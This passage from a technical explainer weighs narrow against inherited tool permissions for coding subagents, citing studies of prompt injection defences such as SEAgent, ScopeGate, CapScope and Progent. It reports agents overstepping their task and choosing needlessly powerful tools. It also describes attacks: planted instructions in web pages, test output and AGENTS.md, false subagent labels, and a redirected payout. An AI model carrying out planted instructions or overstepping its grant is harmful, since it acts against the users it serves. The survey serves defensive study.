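One rule blocks any path that starts with unverified outside content and ends with a moderately or highly sensitive tool that writes or executes something. In the web shop, the path might be:

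web page → code searcher → main agent → edit `tax.py`

SEAgent would refuse the edit, however convincing the searcher's report was and however many agents had passed it on.

Another SEAgent rule stops an unverified agent from using sensitive tools, either directly or through other agents. Ji and colleagues tested it in a smart home where a malicious search agent couldn't open the front door itself, so it asked the lock agent to open it. The request succeeded without SEAgent and failed with it.

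That is a single worked example. The larger tests used single agents that read hostile text from tools or databases. On AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt injection tests, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an undefended agent and never against SEAgent. On InjecAgent, another such set, attacks on the undefended agent succeeded 7% to 80% of the time, depending on the type of attack, and SEAgent again reduced the rate to zero.

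The zeros partly reflect how well the rules matched the tests. For example, one rule stops sensitive personal data from reaching the email tool, and InjecAgent's data theft attacks send the data by email. SEAgent allows any call that no rule matches, so it can miss an attack that nobody anticipated. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend the opposite default, refusing access unless a rule grants it.

SEAgent wrongly blocked two ordinary tasks, which were 5.13% of those that needed three or more tools. It wrongly blocked none that needed one or two. In both blocked tasks, the agent read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but then SEAgent would also trust anything an attacker added there.

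Coding agents would often run into this problem. If the searcher looks up tax rates on a public website, the rule could stop the parent from writing those rates into `tax.py`. The researchers ran SEAgent on a multi-agent benchmark, but without the labels and rules, so that test doesn't measure how often they would block legitimate collaboration between agents.

### When a label decides who gets the work

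An orchestrator also chooses which subagent gets each task, and that choice can determine which permissions are used. It usually has only the subagents' names and descriptions to base the choice on. If those are false, a harmful subagent may receive a role it wouldn't otherwise get.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a benchmark called TrustFork. In each task, an orchestrator had four subagents, one of which had a hidden harmful goal or ignored an obvious risk. The orchestrator couldn't change any files itself, so every change went through a subagent it had authorised. The researchers varied what the orchestrator saw about each subagent: the model's name, whether it was a top model or a cheaper one, and whether it was from the orchestrator's model family. These labels could be true, false or hidden.

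They built 1,890 tasks from 30 scenarios and ran them on 16 combinations of model and harness (OpenCode, OpenClaw or Pi), which gave 27,826 valid runs. A language model scored the runs, and its scores agreed reasonably well with experts' scores on a sample of 96. The figures for the labels come from the eight OpenCode combinations.

| What the orchestrator did | Label changed | True label | False label |
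|---|---|---|---|
| Obtained the risky response | Model family | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| Gave the risky subagent work | Model family | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| Let the risky response govern what was done | Model family | 18.1% | 25.3% |
| Gave the risky subagent work | Model name | 64.2% | 79.1% |
| Gave the risky subagent permission | Top or cheaper model | 13.9% | 19.2% |

The false labels had a large effect on whose response the orchestrator obtained and a smaller one on what it finally did. These differences may not be due to the labels alone, because in the examples that Mao and colleagues compare, the models behind the labels change too. The models may also vary with the labels in the averages. Each scenario has 63 versions, which is just enough for every combination of seven label settings, three harmful goals and three rules about how many subagents to consult, but too few to also try every label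 with every group of models.

The paper's main finding is that when another subagent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still adopted it or carried it out in 72.0% of cases, averaged over the 16 systems. The rate ranged from 48.0% to 100%. However, the researchers count only 760 runs in which a subagent kept its authority after being contradicted, less than 3% of the benchmark's total. Often no contradiction reached the orchestrator.

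When all four subagents replied and one objected, the risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator changed course before the first action, and in 56.5% if it changed course afterwards. Once a dangerous action was complete, the agents undid the harm in only 3.9% of cases.

Mao and colleagues then tested three defences with one model, Minimax-M3:

- **Hiding the labels** improved 20 of 24 scores, although the score for harm at the end of the task got slightly worse in two of the three harnesses.
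- **Certifying the labels as genuine** made the final harm score worse in all three. The researchers' explanation is that a certified label makes a risky subagent more credible. Proof of which model a subagent runs on doesn't show that its advice is safe.
- **Requiring a check before any change** improved most scores in OpenCode and Pi but only two of eight in OpenClaw, where the orchestrator rarely received a safer response to compare. In OpenCode, it more than doubled the time per task, from 153 to 341 seconds.

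Claude Code has a related safeguard for messages. If a newer agent has taken over a name that Claude used earlier in the conversation, Claude Code refuses to deliver the message and reports the change. This prevents mix-ups between agents, but it can't detect whether the description Claude relies on when delegating is misleading.

### Checking each call before it takes effect

Attacks in any direction usually end with a tool call. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, argues that many frameworks check too little at that point. For example, a framework might check that the refund agent has `issue_refund` in its tool list and that the amount is a number, but not whether the agent is allowed to send that amount to that account.

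Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment services. All limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy before running it. Developers can add such a check. In a demonstration with LangChain, a fixed request to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account went through to a simulated payment system.

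ScopeGate, the proposed remedy, refuses a call unless it passes every check in the operator's policy:

1. The tool is on the operator's list.
2. Restricted values, such as the receiving account, are on an approved list.
3. Any payment is within a set limit.
4. The call has a key that prevents duplicate payments, if the tool requires one.

The operator has to write the policy without using any model's output. Otherwise, an attacker who misled the model could also change the rules.

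ScopeGate blocked the redirected payout, all 48 unauthorised calls in a prepared test, and all 29 from an attacking model that learned why each earlier attempt had failed. Testing also revealed that an early version accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", which Mellafe Zuvic fixed. All ten legitimate calls in a separate test went through, but with so few calls, the true rate of wrongful refusals could plausibly be as high as one in four. The tests didn't involve subagents, although the check would apply equally to a call from a parent or a child.

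Under ScopeGate's rules, a misled agent could still send money to an approved account that was owed nothing, as long as the amount was within the limit, so the web shop would still need its own check inside `issue_refund`.

Mellafe Zuvic also measured how often models attempt unauthorised calls when a planted instruction presents those calls as part of the user's task. The average was 60.3% for 12 cheaper models and 18.9% for 15 top models, with wide variation in both groups. Developers often run subagents on cheaper models. If those subagents inherit all their parent's tools, the agents that are easiest to mislead may have the same access as the main agent.

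## What does narrowing a subagent's permissions gain, and what does it cost?

Narrowing a subagent's permissions can greatly reduce the damage when an attacker misleads it. In an experiment that ran the same coding tasks under different permissions, attacks succeeded in 47 of 75 runs when every agent had full access, and in 3 of 75 when each agent had only what its step required. The narrowed agents took about twice as long and finished slightly fewer repairs. Narrowing permissions may also improve tool choice and reduce conflicting edits, but there is less evidence for these gains.

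### Counting the dangerous combinations

An attacker who plants an instruction needs an agent that reads it and a tool that can carry it out. One rough measure of exposure is therefore the number of harmful tools held by agents that read untrusted text:

*N* = Σ |*T*(*a*) ∩ *H*|, summed over every agent *a* that reads untrusted text

Here *T*(*a*) is the agent's tool pool and *H* is the set of tools that can do serious harm.

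Suppose the parent in the web shop has six tools: read, search, fetch, test, edit and deploy. The last two are the harmful ones. The parent starts a researcher that looks up tax rates on the web, a tester that runs the test suite and a fixer that changes code. All four agents read text that an outsider may have influenced. The researcher reads web pages, the tester reads test output, the fixer reads code comments and the parent reads the subagents' reports.

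| Agent | Tools under the allowlists | Harmful tools, full inheritance | Harmful tools, allowlists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | All six | 2 | 2 |
| Researcher | fetch | 2 | 0 |
| Tester | read, test | 2 | 0 |
| Fixer | read, search, edit | 2 | 1 |
| Total, *N* | | 8 | 3 |

The allowlists remove five of the eight pairs. Two of the remaining three belong to the parent, so the subagents' allowlists don't affect them. The count weights every pair equally, although a bad deployment usually does more harm than a bad edit. It also doesn't estimate how often an attack would succeed.

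### A task that needs a withheld tool

Suppose the sales tax rises and the fixer updates `tax.py` correctly. One test still fails because `expected.json`, which lists the totals the tests check against, contains an old amount. The tester finds the cause. Under full inheritance, it corrects the file, reruns the tests and reports success.

Under the allowlists, the tester can't edit `expected.json`, so it reports the problem to the parent. The parent starts the fixer to change the file, then has the tester rerun the tests. The job now takes three subagent runs instead of one, and a detail can get lost at each handover. If the tester reports only that a test fails, the parent may decide the new tax rate is wrong and tell the fixer to undo it.

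The parent could save time by editing the file itself, but an instruction planted in the test output could reach the parent the same way as a legitimate request from the tester. Withholding the edit tool from the tester means another agent handles the request before anything changes, which helps only if that agent checks the request.

The developer may eventually tire of the extra steps and add edit to the tester's list. *N* then rises from 3 to 4.

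### The same repairs with shared and separate permissions

In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) compared inherited and narrowed permissions using CapScope, a permission system they built for the coding agent Pi. In every run, an orchestrator delegated work to a runner that ran the failing tests, a patcher that edited the code and a verifier that ran the tests again. Only the permissions varied between runs.

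| Permissions | Runs in which the attack succeeded | Successful repairs | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access for every agent | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed list of prohibitions for all agents | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| Separate permissions for each agent (CapScope) | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

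The 75 runs in each row are three attempts at each combination of five small Python bugs and five places to hide an instruction. The hidden instruction told the agent to run a utility in the project or write to a project file. Such an action could be legitimate in other maintenance work, but fixing the bug didn't require it. The fixed prohibitions made almost no difference because they covered familiar dangers such as `.env` files and `sudo`, not these actions.

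The task policy was a stronger test of shared permissions. Before any agent opened a file, a model read the user's request and the project's file names and predicted which permissions the repair would need. The resulting policy stopped some attacks, but all the agents shared it. Because the patcher had to edit source code, the runner could edit source code too.

CapScope starts with the same kind of prediction but uses it as a ceiling. When the orchestrator delegates a subtask, it requests permissions for the subagent, and CapScope drops any that exceed the ceiling. The orchestrator can request permissions that it can't use itself, so a read-only orchestrator can start a patcher that can write. This avoids the problem with PraisonAI's default policy, which left the refund agent with no tools. In the worked count, a similar design could let the fixer edit without letting the parent edit.

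Under CapScope, the model was no harder to mislead. It still attempted the planted action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the permission checks stopped all but three of those attempts. All three successes came through `AGENTS.md`, a repository instruction file that loads automatically. According to Bouras and colleagues, an attack can still succeed if a subagent receives more access than its task needs, or if the planted text influences the task that the orchestrator writes and the permissions that go with it.

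Seven repairs failed under CapScope, compared with three under full access. In two of the seven, the predicted ceiling left out permission to edit the source code. In two others, the runner worked out the right edit, but the orchestrator never passed it to the patcher, as could happen with the web shop's tester. In the remaining three, the tests passed but the session ran out of time. With 75 runs per setting, a difference of four repairs could easily be chance, but the difference between 33 and 3 successful attacks is too large to be chance.

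Runs under CapScope took more than twice as long on average as runs under full access, but five runs that reached the 15-minute limit raised the CapScope average. The median CapScope run took 208 seconds. Much of the delay probably came from the model repeating refused calls, which it did in 27 of the 34 runs where it attempted the planted action. Every run contained an attack, so the delay may be smaller in ordinary work.

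The experiment tested one inexpensive model, qwen3.5-flash, on small repairs. The permissions a subagent needs would be harder to predict for a large refactoring or a long investigation, so more tasks might fail.

### Mistakes and unnecessary power

An agent can also do damage when nobody is attacking it. *Overeager Coding Agents*, a 2026 paper, examines agents that go beyond what the user asked for in ordinary tasks such as tidying up a project. Users rarely list everything that is off-limits, so the agent has to infer it. A subagent often has even less information, because it sees only its parent's description of the task. If it has no way to delete files, it can't delete a folder the user wanted to keep, even if it guesses wrong about what is off-limits.

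Models also choose high-privilege tools when low-privilege ones would do. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, and any one of the six could complete it. The researchers made some calls to the low-privilege tools fail with temporary faults, such as connection errors, and recorded whether the model used a high-privilege tool before trying all the low-privilege ones.

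Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B but below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Failures made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only five tasks, but switched to a powerful tool after trying one weaker tool in 13 tasks and after trying two in 35.

In these tasks, a developer could have removed the powerful tools without losing anything, because the others were sufficient. Removing them is harder in real work. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) points out that terminal tools often complement each other, and that a task may legitimately need to write files or run programs.

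A harness can also keep all the tools and tell the model how powerful each one is. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models on the same 544 tasks. Showing each tool's privilege reduced unnecessary use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format didn't help. On most models, the labels mainly delayed the switch to powerful tools until weaker ones had failed. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege helped more. In the best case, the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to only 51.1%.

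Training can also reduce the use of unnecessarily powerful tools, but it has to target this behaviour. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer weaker tools, and its rate of unnecessary escalation fell to 27.0%. General safety training made two other models much more likely to refuse harmful requests, but one used unnecessarily powerful tools only slightly less often, and the other used them more often.

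Yang and Parkinson's teams both tested single agents. Their results still matter for subagents, which developers often run on cheaper models.

A shorter tool list also leaves more room in the subagent's context. For example, if each tool description takes 300 tokens, 40 tools use 12,000 tokens and five use 1,500. A model would plausibly also choose better among five tools than among 40, but Yang and colleagues didn't test this because they always offered six. Each additional specialised subagent adds text to the parent's context, because the parent needs a description of it. According to Anthropic, Claude Code warns the user at startup if the descriptions of custom subagents total more than 15,000 tokens.

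### Fewer agents that can edit

If *n* agents can edit the same files, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs could make conflicting changes. Under full inheritance, the web shop has four such agents and six pairs. The allowlists leave one pair, the parent and the fixer, and those two can't conflict if the parent waits for the fixer to finish.

Worktrees also stop agents from overwriting each other's files, and they let every agent keep its editing tool, but someone still has to merge the changes. A single fixer avoids most of that merging, though it may become a bottleneck if the task has several independent edits.

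The case for this gain rests mainly on that reasoning and on OpenAI's advice to be careful with parallel edits. Bouras and colleagues measured attacks, repairs and time, but not conflicting edits.

### What happens to ordinary tasks

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should measure how well a permission system prevents attacks, but also how often it refuses legitimate actions, how much work it gives the user and how much delay it adds. Most experiments that measure these drawbacks use single agents.

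*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts which tools an agent can call and what values it can pass to them. For example, a policy might allow Slack messages only to Alice. A model writes the initial policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A separate program checks each change and applies it automatically if it only removes permissions. Any change that adds permissions needs approval.

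With GPT-4o and no defence, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time on AgentDojo and 70.3% of the time on Agent Security Bench, another set of tests. Progent cut these rates to 1.0% and 3.9%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. In these tests, every expansion of the policy was approved automatically. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion instead, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo. Only 6% of policy changes needed approval, so the extra prompts may be manageable, although people often approve dangerous requests.

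The researchers also tested a simpler defence that used a model to select the tools the task needed and removed the rest. It completed fewer tasks than Progent and let more attacks through. It didn't check the values in a call, so it could only block email entirely or allow email to anyone. An ordinary subagent allowlist has the same weakness.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) reports a clearer drawback. It tests a system that narrows permissions at each delegation and blocks dangerous combinations of actions, such as reading confidential data and then sending a message outside the company. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 949 pairs of a task and an attack, the share of tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval. It fell by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions, so having nobody to approve them accounted for 5.3 of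 the 13.9 points.

Muruaga tested security separately by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the run, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. The success rate for data theft, which had ranged from 75% to 100% depending on the type of work, fell to zero. These live tests used single agents. Muruaga tested delegation in 99 scripted chains of two to eight steps. Scripted chains can show that the rules work as designed, but not how well real subagents finish their tasks.

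When a model already resists the attacks, restricting its permissions may block legitimate work without improving security. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports a banking test in which neither of two current models fell for an attack, even without a defence. Adding a strict allowlist reduced the share of tasks they completed from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. The test had only 20 combinations of task and attack, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

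| Experiment | Agents tested | Attack success | Effect on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouras and colleagues | Orchestrator and three subagents | 47 of 75 runs to 3 of 75 | 72 repairs to 68 |
| Shi and colleagues, *Progent* | Single agent, AgentDojo | 39.9% to 1.0% | About the same |
| Muruaga | Single agent | Data theft from 75–100% to 0% | 8.6 to 13.9 points lower |
| *aiAuthZ* | Single agent | Already 0% | 100% to 80% |

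### Failures that nobody notices

In an unattended run, a missing tool can lead to an incomplete answer instead of an obvious failure. Before version 2.1.280, for example, Claude Code silently removed `LSP`, a tool that finds where code defines and uses a function, from background subagents. If a developer gave a code-search subagent `LSP` and `Read`, it would have had only `Read` when run in the background. It might then have missed some uses of a function, and the parent would have had no obvious reason to doubt its report.

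Some features make failures easier to see. OpenAI's June 2026 Codex documentation describes an experimental tool that starts one subagent for each row of a spreadsheet. Each subagent must report a result exactly once, and Codex marks the row with an error if the subagent exits without reporting. Claude Code marks a subagent's output as partial if the subagent reaches its turn limit. Neither feature catches a subagent that finishes normally after skipping a step it couldn't perform. A developer can ask each subagent to list the steps it skipped, but that depends on the subagent detecting what it missed.

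### Writing and maintaining the lists

A developer who writes an allowlist in advance has to guess what the parent will delegate. The parent knows the task, so it could choose the permissions at launch, but current models aren't very good at this. *ClawArena-Team* (2026) tested twelve models that had to create subagents and choose their tools and folders in 41 scenarios. None exceeded 50% precision when granting access to the workspace, so at least half of the access each model granted was unnecessary.

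*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) tries to improve this with training. The researchers used Agent Skills, which describe the steps of a job and the tools and files each step needs. From these they produced 2,871 examples of delegated work with suitable permissions, and used them to train two models. The larger, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, had these scores on the ClawArena-Team benchmark:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
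|---|---|---|
| Precision of tool permissions | 59.9% | 73.3% |
| Precision of workspace permissions | 35.4% | 59.5% |
| Tasks completed | 45.0% | 56.6% |

The model granted permissions more precisely and completed more tasks, so greater precision doesn't have to reduce task completion. But the model also learned how to delegate and carry out work during training, so narrower permissions may not have caused the increase in completed tasks. Training on a different set of examples raised task completion to 48.1% but lowered workspace precision to 22.4%.

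Sometimes there is no single smallest set of permissions for a task, a problem that *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines. Suppose a subagent needs one customer's latest order. One permission lets it read every customer's orders, and another lets it read everything about that customer, including their address and messages. Either is enough for the task, but neither is contained in the other, so someone has to decide which information is more sensitive.

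A developer can also test whether a permission is necessary. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes one permission at a time and checks whether the agent's work still passes its tests. The method is designed to find suspicious instruction files in repositories, but it could also work for subagent definitions. However, a tool needed only for a rare problem will look unnecessary if no test includes that problem.

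A subagent's tool list may not take effect. If the opening `---` isn't on the first line of a subagent file, Claude Code treats the file as documentation and doesn't report this in the session. The parent may then give the work to the general-purpose agent, which has far more tools. If two files in the same `agents` directory define subagents with the same name, Claude Code loads only one, and no documented rule determines which. The `/doctor` command reports such duplicates.

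When Muruaga removed a single prohibited combination from a policy, the success rate of simulated data theft rose from zero to 39.9%.

### When a short list is misleading

The web shop's tester has no editing tool, but it runs whatever code is in the tests. If an attacker adds a test that changes `tax.py`, the tester will make the change when it runs that test, unless a sandbox prevents it. If we count effective authority, this adds at least one pair to the three.

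CapScope has the same limitation. It can restrict the runner to `pytest`, a program that runs Python tests, but `pytest` loads code from the project. The runner's `grep` command may also read files outside the folders it has permission to read. Bouras and colleagues therefore recommend a sandbox as well.

A short list of permissions becomes dangerous if people rely on it too much. For example, a developer might turn off approvals for the tester because it "only runs tests", removing a check that could have stopped the attack.

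### The case for full inheritance

One argument against narrowing is that all the agents in a session usually work for the same person on the same project, so the important boundary is the one around the whole session, and internal boundaries mostly get in the way. A developer can set up one sandbox and one limited set of credentials, test them thoroughly and apply them to every agent. These limits also cover the parent, whereas restricting the subagents' lists leaves the parent's two harmful tools in place. Subagents can still finish jobs that turn out differently than expected, and the developer has no separate lists to maintain.

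A multi-agent test of Progent offers some support for this. Shi and colleagues gave a coordinator and six subagents a single shared policy because all of them acted for the same user. The policy blocked more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it, and the agents completed a similar share of tasks. A shared policy also prevents an agent from getting around its own limits by asking a less restricted agent to act.

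That test didn't compare the shared policy with separate ones. When Bouras and colleagues made that comparison, the shared policy still let through 33 attacks. The results may differ because of the tasks, since a shared policy works well when the same limits suit every agent. A rule that allows messages only to Alice can suit every agent, but permission to edit source code was necessary for the patcher and dangerous for the runner.

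### The case for narrow defaults

Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent can't misuse a credential that isn't in its context, however it reasons or tries to avoid detection. This protection works even if the model doesn't recognise an attack and the developer didn't predict it, and it also covers mistakes. Many subagents search, test or review, and rarely need to edit or deploy. A developer can add a missing tool later, but a leaked password or deleted database may be much harder to fix.

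Codex subagents inherit many of their settings, but OpenAI still advises developers to make custom agents "narrow and opinionated" and to give each one tools that match its job.

How much narrowing is worth depends on what an attacker could reach. Let *q* be the share of tasks that contain a planted instruction, *L* the loss from a successful attack and *C* the cost of a failed task. Ignoring the extra time and the upkeep, narrowing pays if

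*q* × (fall in attack success) × *L* > (rise in task failures) × *C*

In the experiment by Bouras and colleagues, the rate of successful attacks fell by 44/75, or about 58.7 percentage points, and the task failure rate rose by 4/75, or about 5.3 points. Suppose the harm from a successful attack, *L*, is 1,000 times the harm from a failed task, *C*. Narrowing is then worthwhile if more than about one task in 11,000 contains an attack. If a stronger model falls for only 1% of attacks, and narrowing stops all of them, the threshold is about one task in 190. In a disposable container with no valuable data, *L* might be no larger than *C*, and with the stronger model narrowing would never be worthwhile. The ratio of 1,000 is only an example, and the difference in failures is uncertain, but the calculation shows why the best default depends on the setting.

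### Which tasks favour each default

Full inheritance suits exploratory work where nobody can predict the next step, such as tracking down an unfamiliar bug. It also suits a fork that continues the parent's work, since the fork needs the same background and probably the same tools. Full inheritance is safest when the session runs in a sandbox, uses trusted files and has no live credentials.

Narrow permissions suit repeated jobs with predictable needs, especially if the subagent reads web pages or messages from strangers. They are also more valuable when the subagent runs on a cheaper model or when the session can reach customer data or a live server. Before an unattended run, the developer should test the permissions on realistic tasks, because nobody will be there to approve a missing one.

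A developer can combine the two by putting one sandbox around the session and giving shorter lists to the subagents most exposed to untrusted text. In the web shop, the researcher is a good subagent to restrict first, because it reads web pages that anyone could have written and doesn't need to edit or deploy anything to look up a tax rate.
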